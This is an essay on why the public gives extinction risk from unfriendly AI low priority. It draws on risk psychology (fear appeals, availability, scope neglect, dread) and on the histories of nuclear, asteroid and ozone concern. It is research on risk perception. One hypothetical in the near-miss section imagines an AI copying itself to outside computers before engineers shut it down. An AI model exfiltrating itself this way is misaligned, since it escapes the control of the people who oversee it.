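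### Fear with and without a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of why frightening messages move some people to act and drive others away. People who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they stop thinking about it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether a remedy exists that works and that they can carry out. Witte called this judgement efficacy. People who believe they have such a remedy try to control the danger, while the others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever warned them.

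Applied to unfriendly AI, the model gives four combinations:

| | Believes that action could help | Believes that nothing could help |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a serious danger | Follows the news, supports safety rules, may vote on the issue | Changes the subject, jokes, or decides that the experts exaggerate |
| Sees little danger | Accepts a cheap precaution but does not ask for one | Ignores the subject |

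A voter who fears AI and believes that governments could enforce a safety standard is in the top left. If she then decides that China or a rival company would build the AI anyway, she moves to the top right, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. More frightening news would move people from the bottom row to the top, but it would also lead those who see no remedy to avoid the subject.

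Denial makes this hard to test with polls. People who have calmed their fear by deciding that the danger is exaggerated will tell a pollster that it is small, the same answer as people who never saw a danger. The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely have not denied the danger, but some of them may be fatalists.

Individuals can also do less by themselves about AI than about health, where researchers have done most of the tests of efficacy. A smoker can quit alone, but one voter can do almost nothing about AI except join with others. Peak-oil believers often prepared individually for the collapse they expected, but nobody can prepare that way for extinction.

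In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better if they also told people that they could respond, as Witte's model predicts. The model also predicts that such messages can backfire when people feel unable to respond, but the researchers found no conditions under which they did. Feeling unable to respond seems to weaken the effect of fear without usually reversing it.

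Experiments on climate change give a more mixed picture. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that dire messages increased scepticism about global warming among people who strongly believe that the world is just, while messages that ended with possible solutions did not. A much larger experiment, published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased the sharing of climate information the most, by about 12 percentage points. No approach made people work harder at a tedious online task that earned money for planting trees, and several made them do less. Fear may therefore increase attention more easily than effort. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that Billet believes dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation, but his own survey suggests the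 opposite for people who expect humans to cause the end of the world.

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, an essay in an online forum on AI, makes a similar case to Witte's without the psychology. It argues that people tired of crises have no choice but to ignore one they think is inevitable. It therefore advises pessimists to give the public the impression that the chance of doom is above 5% without action and below 95% with it, because otherwise people have no reason to act.

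The rule of thumb is useful but not quite right, because the value of acting depends on how much it changes the chance of doom. Following the rule would mean giving up on action that cut the chance from 99% to 96%, even though this would save 240 million lives on average in a world of eight billion. Action that cut it from 6% to 5.9% would pass both of the rule's tests but achieve much less. A commenter objected more fundamentally that pessimists had rejected the proposed solutions because they had examined them and expected them to fail. If the pessimists are right, encouraging the public would mislead it.

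Outright fatalism about AI does not seem very common in the United States. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, without giving arguments for either side, 57% supported it and 22% opposed it. Some supporters may have doubted that a pause would work but agreed anyway, since agreeing required nothing of them. Pollsters would learn more by asking people who fear AI whether they think any law could make a difference.

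### Optimism about one's own future

The opposite explanation is that people worry too little because they are too hopeful. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, students thought they were more likely than others to experience the good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience the bad ones, such as a heart attack. Psychologists call this optimism bias.

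In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that statistics could produce much of this result without any bias. Suppose that 80 of 100 people have a 2% risk of a disease and the other 20 have a 17% risk. The average risk is 5%, so 80 people are right to say theirs is below average. If each of them answers −1 and each of the others answers +1, the group's average answer is −0.6, which looks like optimism even though everyone is correct. Other psychologists replied that people also show unrealistic optimism in studies that use different methods, and the dispute has continued.

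Even if the bias is real, Weinstein's version of it cannot apply to extinction, because nobody can expect to be safer than others in an event that kills everyone. The bias fits AI's effect on work much better. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. These figures do not prove a bias, since an impact need not be harmful and some people do have safer jobs than others. But they suggest one way people could think AI is important for the country without feeling any urgency about it.

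A general feeling that things usually turn out well could still reduce worry about extinction. But people who often use AI, who might be expected to feel this way, were more worried than those who never use it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so general anxiety probably does not explain the whole gap. Age may explain some of it, if the frequent users were mostly young.

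## Why people worry less about dangers nobody has experienced

Frequent AI users have seen more of what it can do, which may be why they worry more about it, but even they have never seen an AI try to wipe out humanity. People can accept that an event is possible and still feel little about it if it has never happened. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used findings from psychology to explain why people neglect extinction, before researchers had run experiments on that subject. He also warned readers not to accuse others of bias too readily. A flaw in somebody's reasoning does not settle the technical question of whether AI could kill everyone.

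In 2016, the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener made a related argument about what he calls the tragedy of the uncommons. In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, each person gains by taking more, but everyone ends up worse off. Societies can learn from such failures when they recur, but not from a catastrophe that has never happened. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, lists three reasons these risks are neglected: people cannot recall an example, huge numbers of victims numb them, and the law deters too little, presumably because no court would be left to punish whoever caused the disaster. The third reason applies more to companies and governments than to the public.

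### Judging danger by remembered examples

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause of death.

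Nobody can remember the extinction of their own species, however likely it is, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that the danger is small. People who judge risks from memory will still tend to underestimate it.

One famous demonstration of availability has not held up well. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people wrongly think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, supposedly because words that begin with R come to mind more easily. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998, they found no sign that ease of recall distorted people's estimates.

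The British survey on causes of extinction gives the idea mixed support. The causes people named most often, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, all have recent examples. But people named asteroids far more often than AI, although nobody alive has seen one destroy a city. Learning about the dinosaurs can apparently make people worry about asteroids without that experience.

Films might do the same for AI. Yudkowsky complained that journalists mention *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case. Treating the film this way should make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine and so seem more likely. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, warn that films can also make the danger easy to dismiss, so availability doesn't clearly predict how worried people will be about AI.

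### Learning from experience and from description

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some people read each option's possible payments and their probabilities. Others pressed buttons to sample the options for as long as they liked before choosing. Those who read the description gave rare outcomes more weight than those who sampled. In 2018, Dirk Wulff and colleagues reviewed more than 70,000 such choices and found the same gap, which arose mostly because people stopped sampling before they had seen the rare outcome.

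Personal experience is also a small sample. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a person who lives 50 years has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

People know about extinction from AI only by description, so these experiments suggest they will probably give it too much weight when somebody tells them about it. That fits the Rethink Priorities survey, in which the median American estimate was about a 15% chance by 2100. Between such conversations, though, each year of using AI without a disaster may make the danger feel smaller. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) similarly argues that people judge risk by emotional memories, and nobody has an emotional memory of extinction.

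Experience of small harms can also lead people to underestimate larger ones. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees stopped the frequent small floods, so people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then did so much damage that the yearly average rose. Somebody who has seen AI invent a quotation or fake a photograph may likewise assume it can do nothing worse.

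People are bad at imagining exponential growth, and the past is a poor guide to it. An ability that doubles every six months becomes about a thousand times greater in five years. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is one reason scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic to the public.

### Large numbers and distant events

In a 1993 study, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Yudkowsky calls this scope neglect. In one of his examples involving human lives, people would pay only four times as much to prevent deaths from a contaminant in drinking water when the number of deaths was about 600 times higher.

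One explanation is that people's emotional response to deaths follows a logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds no more distress than going from 10 to 100. On that scale, the death of all eight billion people would feel only 1.65 times as bad as the death of one million (9.9 divided by 6, the base-10 logarithms of the two numbers).

The bird study is an extreme case. The economist Richard Carson pointed out in 1997 that most such studies found people willing to pay more for a larger benefit. Scope neglect also cannot by itself explain why unfriendly AI ranks so low. Someone who feels no worse about eight billion deaths than about one million should still care a great deal about unfriendly AI, since a disaster that killed a million Americans would top polls of public concerns.

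Psychological distance could weaken worry further. According to a theory by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about events that are far away in time or space, happen to people unlike them, or seem hypothetical. This differs from discounting, because a harm can feel vague without counting for less. Extinction from AI is hypothetical and, for many people, far off in time. But it would happen everywhere and kill everyone, so it is not distant in space or in whom it affects.

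Campaigners have long tried to make climate change feel closer, but a 2023 review by Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues found that most people already see it as happening here and now. The review also found that making it seem closer in experiments mostly did not lead people to do more about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is useful evidence about persuasion, but it does not show why existential risk came last. Extinction is unfamiliar, impersonal and frightening, any of which could explain the result, and some readers may also think it unlikely.

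They also blame a reluctance to think about death, citing terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview. Support for the theory weakened when 21 laboratories in a project called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of its central findings, whether or not the original researchers had helped design the study.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Other research on risk predicts that unfriendly AI should frighten people. From the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many scales, such as how voluntary, controllable or well understood each one was. Most of the differences came down to two dimensions, which Slovic set out in *Perception of risk* (1987):

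- Dread is high for hazards that feel frightening and uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and put the risk on different people from those who benefit.
- Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called unknown risk, is high for new hazards that people cannot observe and whose harm comes late.

Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, who mostly thought in terms of expected deaths, ranked it twentieth. People wanted stricter regulation of hazards they dreaded more.

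An AI more capable than humans would also seem to score high on both dimensions, because it would be new, hard to understand, beyond control and potentially fatal to everyone. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, says that such events generally score high on both, so people see them as very threatening. This conflicts with Wiener's claim that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

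The evidence on AI favours Slovic over Wiener. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did. That study covered AI broadly rather than extinction specifically, but the public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI is also about five times the one AI specialists gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

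Researchers have also rated AI on Slovic's scales. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduces ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales such as calm to dread and known to unknown. But a rating of "artificial intelligence" covers chatbots and medical software as well as unfriendly AI. Asking people to rate a machine more capable than humans would be a better test.

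Slovic's participants rated hazards presented to them, so his dimensions may not predict which hazards people mention unprompted. People can therefore dread a hazard when asked about it and still give it low priority.

How much people like a technology also affects how risky it seems to them, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that telling people about a technology's benefits made them think its risks were smaller, although they were told nothing about the risks. Emir Efendić and colleagues largely replicated this in 2021, except that telling people the benefits were low did not make the risks seem higher. Yudkowsky admits he made the same mistake. He expected more benefits from AI than from any other technology, and at first it caused him no anxiety. But frequent users of AI, who presumably like it, worry more than other people do.

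PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which perceived benefit best predicted how positively people judged various AI scenarios, followed by perceived risk. The perceived likelihood of a scenario made no significant difference. If people judge extinction in the same way, persuading them that it is more likely might do little to change their overall attitude to AI.

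### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war would end humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.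 The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

They randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans:

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
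| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long, far better future | 77% | 67% |

Respondents given the reminder read that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. Those given the last version also read that this long future would have no war, crime or depression. All four changes raised the share significantly in Britain, but in the United States the effect of sterilisation was not significant. This weakens the researchers' explanation that people concentrate on immediate deaths, though the zebra result still supports it.

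Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad when asked the basic question. So did 86% of people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, but that group had only 28 people.

The usual answer to the basic question is not necessarily a mistake. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants chose the first difference. Some of them may have considered the long-term future and decided that people who will never exist lose nothing, a view some philosophers share.

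The answer also doesn't explain why people would neglect unfriendly AI, because a person who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than 6.4 billion deaths still has an excellent reason to prevent it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called extinction bad, and people felt strongly that humanity should prevent it (an average of 6.0 out of 7).

### How likely it must be, and who should act

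*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans surveyed in July 2022 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues in 2024, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

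People were sharply divided over where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.7, whereas it would have been 2.3 if people had placed extinction at random among the eight positions. Many people must therefore have ranked it close to the top or the bottom.

The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In a Chinese sample the figures were 15% and 40%. The threshold looks far too high to anyone who multiplies the chance by the number of deaths. Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's minds:

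- In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked one group how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over issues such as health care.
- In an experiment with 568 Americans, they taught one group for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. Priority did not change, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

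Coleman and colleagues' figures give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants who had received neither treatment gave slightly more priority to extinction risk than to other issues in the first experiment (0.54), and slightly less in the second (−0.68). The samples and questions differed somewhat, but fixed priorities should not change direction so easily. The results do count against the idea that people would put extinction risk first if they understood the arithmetic.

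People may also leave the problem to somebody else. In the 2022 survey, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. When people were asked in 2024 who could meaningfully reduce it, they rated governments 5.8 out of 7 on average, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and typical citizens 3.0. The question was about ability, not duty, but someone with these views could reasonably expect governments to deal with the risk while they worry about their own bills.

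Yudkowsky suggests that people also look to one another to see whether there is an emergency. In a 1960s experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, 75% of people who were alone when smoke came under a door reported it. Only 10% reported it when two people working with the researchers were in the room and ignored the smoke. If most people worry about AI but seldom mention it, they will look calm to one another.

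Later research has found limits to this bystander effect. A 2019 study of security footage from three countries, by Richard Philpot and colleagues, found that somebody intervened in about nine out of ten public conflicts, and that help was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is easier to recognise than the danger from AI, which, like the smoke, might be nothing.

### Warning events and near misses

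If people judge danger by examples, a deadly accident involving AI should make extinction seem more likely, at least until the memory fades. Slovic's work suggests that the number of deaths would matter less than what the accident seemed to reveal about the technology. People may treat a small failure of a dreaded, unfamiliar technology as a sign that nobody controls it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that events experts consider minor often cause strong public concern because social and psychological responses can magnify them.

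The flood research suggests the opposite, because people could come to treat an accident that kills 50 people as the measure of how bad AI accidents get. Both effects may happen at once. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, surveyed a small sample just before and just after the 1986 reactor accident. Afterwards, people dreaded nuclear power more and felt they knew more about it, but rated its risks as less severe. This may be because they had imagined something worse before and now judged the risks by a real accident.

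An event that causes no harm is even more ambiguous. In experiments published in 2011, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people were less inclined to protect a home against a hurricane if they learned that it had escaped damage in earlier storms, even though those escapes were luck and did not make the next storm any weaker. The researchers later found that people relax if a near miss is described as a disaster that did not happen, but take more care if it is described as one that almost did.

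Suppose engineers catch an AI copying itself to outside computers and shut it down within an hour. The company could present this as proof that its safeguards work, while a critic could point out that catching it took luck, because the engineer who noticed was about to go home. The same event would reassure people who heard the first account and alarm those who heard the second.

People may draw too narrow a lesson even from an alarming event. Yudkowsky notes that after the attacks of September 11, American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft, although the next attackers could use something else. After an AI accident, the public might demand a ban on the product involved and pay no more attention to unfriendly AI than before.

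## How nuclear war, asteroids, ozone loss and pandemics gained and lost attention

Americans feared nuclear war, asteroid impacts, ozone loss and pandemics long before most of them had heard of unfriendly AI. Each of these dangers later lost much of the public's attention. Their histories can be used to test several explanations for AI's low priority, including the idea that people pay less attention to remote dangers in hard times.

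### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows a regular course, which he called the issue-attention cycle. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints the part of his essay that describes its five stages:

1. Pre-problem. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
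2. Alarmed discovery. A dramatic event makes people aware of the problem, and they are confident that society can soon solve it.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Gradual decline. Some people become discouraged, some avoid a subject that threatens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually in its second stage.
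5. Post-problem. Attention is low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and laws that people created during the second stage usually survive.

Downs thought this cycle shaped public perception more than real conditions did, and that conditions were usually worst before anyone paid attention. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or the powerful, and are not exciting in themselves. He was thinking of poverty and bad public transport. Existential risks fit his description only loosely, because they threaten everyone and have so far harmed hardly anyone.

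*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which came during or just after the peak in public concern. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the years before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs's claim that institutions outlast public excitement, although the whole government grew over the period, which would have raised later activity anyway.

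### Nuclear fear up to the test ban

Two months after the Second World War, Gallup asked Americans whether the country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs. Lyons reports in *Facing Fear in America* that 53% thought so and 22% did not. That confidence was harder to keep after the Soviet Union got its own bomb in 1949 and both countries developed hydrogen bombs.

In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) describes how fallout from nuclear tests reached daily life in the 1950s. An American test in 1954 sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90 had turned up in wheat and milk. Parents could worry about what the tests were doing to their children without having to imagine a war.

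In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Yet only 19% expected a world war within five years (Smith 2003, *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*). If the two surveys are comparable, at least 45% of Americans put war first without expecting one soon. By contrast, many voters now call extinction from AI likely but rank other issues higher. The priority people give a danger evidently depends on more than how close or likely they think it is.

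The share of people who expected war rose and fell sharply. It reached 76% during the Korean War, and climbed back from its 1959 low to 53% in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. American unemployment was nearly 7% at the time, so a weak economy did not keep people from fearing war. John Mueller analysed about 200 such polls in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* and found that the answers moved with Cold War events. This counts against Downs's view that attention mostly ignores real conditions, at least for people's estimates of the danger.

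In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The share of Americans naming Cuba as the most important problem rose from under 2% in August to 31% in November, then fell to 3% by the following September. Researchers interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities at the end of the crisis and just after it. Sixty-five percent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week, compared with 28% that spring, but only 4% had done anything for their safety or survival.

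The crisis also left people less afraid. In Illinois, 45% thought it had made war less likely and 28% more likely. By April 1963 only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. People seem to have treated the near miss as evidence that leaders would pull back in time. They may have been right, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link that year and agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground.

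### Apathy from 1963 to the late 1970s

The Senate ratified the test ban in September 1963, and public interest in nuclear weapons collapsed within months. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention the next spring, and the group disbanded. By 1965, the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen to 16%. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

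The United States kept developing nuclear weapons after the treaty. It carried out more tests in the next five years than in the previous five, now underground, and learned to put several warheads on one missile. Boyer considers two common explanations for the public's indifference and finds both insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people numb themselves to a threat they cannot bear to think about. Others blamed the influence of the armed forces and weapons makers. But both influences were also present in the 1950s, when people were frightened, so they alone cannot explain why the fear faded. The same objection applies to explanations of attention to AI that rest only on lasting features of human psychology.

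Boyer gives more weight to things that did change. The treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, a belief he accepts had "a certain rational basis". Tests moved underground, out of sight, which greatly reduced the fallout and the news coverage. Enthusiasts for nuclear power promised cheap energy and medical wonders, which made atomic technology seem more benign. Strategists argued, in terms few outsiders could follow, that the weapons prevented war because neither side could attack without being destroyed.

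The Vietnam War, which killed people every week and appeared on television every night, also competed with the nuclear danger for attention. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) was the main campaign against nuclear testing, but at a board meeting in 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In 1969, the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. This shift is what we would expect if attention is finite, and it affected even people who had spent years campaigning on the nuclear danger. However, attention to that danger had already collapsed before the United States greatly escalated the war in February 1965.

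Economic hardship did not cause the drop in public attention to nuclear war. The American economy grew without a recession from 1961 to 1969, and unemployment was about 3.5% when 2% of people mentioned nuclear war. As with climate change, a strong economy did not lead people to prioritize a remote danger.

Treaties still provided some protection. By 1975, 106 countries had signed the test ban, and 99 had signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaties had made people safer from fallout but had done much less about the weapons themselves.

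### The freeze movement in a recession

Fear of nuclear war returned at the end of the 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, which revived old fears, and to the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to campaign against nuclear weapons again. US relations with the Soviet Union were also worsening. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to understand and short enough to print on a ballot paper.

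Nearly a million people marched for a nuclear freeze in New York on 12 June 1982, according to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), which also reports that polls in 1982 and 1983 found support above 70%. In 1982, 30% of American voters had a chance to vote on a freeze, in ten states and 37 cities and counties (Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*). Of the ten states, only Arizona rejected it.

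All this happened during what the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* describes as the worst recession since the Second World War. Unemployment was 9.6% in the month of the march and reached 10.8% by the end of the year. That the largest American protest against nuclear weapons took place then suggests that economic hardship does not prevent people from worrying about the end of the world.

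The campaigners even used the hard times to make their case. The march's theme, "Freeze the Arms Race -- Fund Human Needs", presented missiles as a waste of money that poor people needed. A danger that costs money to create is easier to campaign against in a recession than one that costs money to prevent, such as climate change.

The nuclear freeze movement shows that people can express concern and campaign about a long-term risk during economic stress, but it doesn't clearly show that they give the risk priority. In Gallup's annual lists of the country's leading problems, unemployment and the cost of living held the top two places in 1982 and 1983. Fear of war joined them only in 1984, when the economy was recovering. People could support a freeze while fearing for their jobs, and they put jobs first when they had to choose.

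Most supporters also did very little, and the million marchers were less than half a percent of the population. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze. Yet the typical person seldom worried about nuclear war and took no action beyond answering polls. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer and similar odds of dying, who is afraid when someone asks but otherwise gets on with her life.

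On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. William Adams and colleagues polled people before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinion on nuclear policy. The film also came too late to start the freeze campaign, which was already past its peak by 1983, according to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless count it among the films that successfully mobilised the public, and explain that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory. But those memories were fresher in 1969, when hardly anyone mentioned nuclear war.

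The film may have mattered more to President Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. His staff prepared a campaign to keep viewers behind his policies. The campaign included talking points for friendly columnists.

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The study also found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to save. A link between money trouble and fear of catastrophe could therefore arise partly because people who doubt they have a future save less for it.

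Media attention dropped quickly after 1983, and the freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987. The priority the public gave to nuclear war fell more slowly. In January 1986, 11% of Americans still named nuclear war and the arms race as the most pressing problem, compared with 18% for unemployment and recession (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986)). An existential danger can therefore score higher than AI's 1% in this kind of question.

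Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union then improved, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range missiles. By 1992, the psychologists Robert Schatz and Susan Fiske were writing about the rise and fall of nuclear concern in the 1980s. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,300 in 2025.

*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that perceived risk stayed lower for decades after the Cold War, then rose substantially after Russia invaded Ukraine. In a November 2022 survey, 69% of American adults were concerned about nuclear war in the next five years, up eight points from a year earlier (Air & Space Forces Magazine). No movement like the nuclear freeze campaign followed. Institutions can last for decades after public attention fades, but not indefinitely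 unless people defend them. By 2022 the United States had left two of its main treaties with Russia, and the only extension that a third one allowed ran out in February 2026.

### Whether the first Earth Day is another counterexample

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970, four months into a recession. This looks like a second, much weaker example of people caring about a remote danger in bad times. The recession was mild, with unemployment at only 4.6% in April, and concern had already grown during the boom. The share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as one of three problems that should get the government's attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% by 1970.

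The years that followed provide better evidence. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, recalled that the excitement lasted almost a decade, which included the deep recession of 1973–1975. Peters and Hogwood found that two thirds of the environmental reorganisations in their data came in the 1970s, and none before the 1960s. But smog and dirty rivers were visible local problems, so we can learn little from them about dangers that nobody has experienced.

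### Asteroids and protection without public concern

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. The idea gave astronomers a precedent for an extinction caused by an impact.

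After a small asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA to study the danger. In 1992 a group of scientists proposed a search for every large asteroid that might hit the Earth, but little happened until July 1994, when fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Telescopes showed dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. While fragments were still falling, a House committee voted to have NASA plan a search. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal only slightly late.

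The asteroid search cost only about $4 million a year in the 2000s, so the economic growth throughout the period hardly mattered. The search didn't depend on public worry either. Asteroids have never registered as a national problem in Gallup's open question, and no mass movement demanded protection from them. In 2010, 31% of Americans told Pew that they expected an asteroid to hit the Earth by 2050, but most of them presumably did nothing about it.

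Most people support monitoring asteroids when asked. In 2023, 60% told Pew that it should be a top priority for NASA, five times the share that said the same about returning people to the Moon. A few specialists could therefore get what they wanted by persuading NASA and some members of Congress, since there was no organised opposition and the cost was low.

The more expensive part of the work has gone less well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not provide enough money. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city. Even after a much smaller one injured about 1,500 people in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, spending at first rose only to tens of millions of dollars a year. When the public is not worried about a danger, protection against it seems to work best if it costs little.

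### Ozone loss

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Many Americans gave up spray deodorants, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Interest then faded, as Downs would have predicted, while other uses of CFCs kept growing.

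In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in a decade. NASA's satellite images soon showed the loss as a coloured hole over the South Pole. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later agreements ended it almost entirely. The American economy was growing at the time, so we can't infer from this case what would have happened in a recession.

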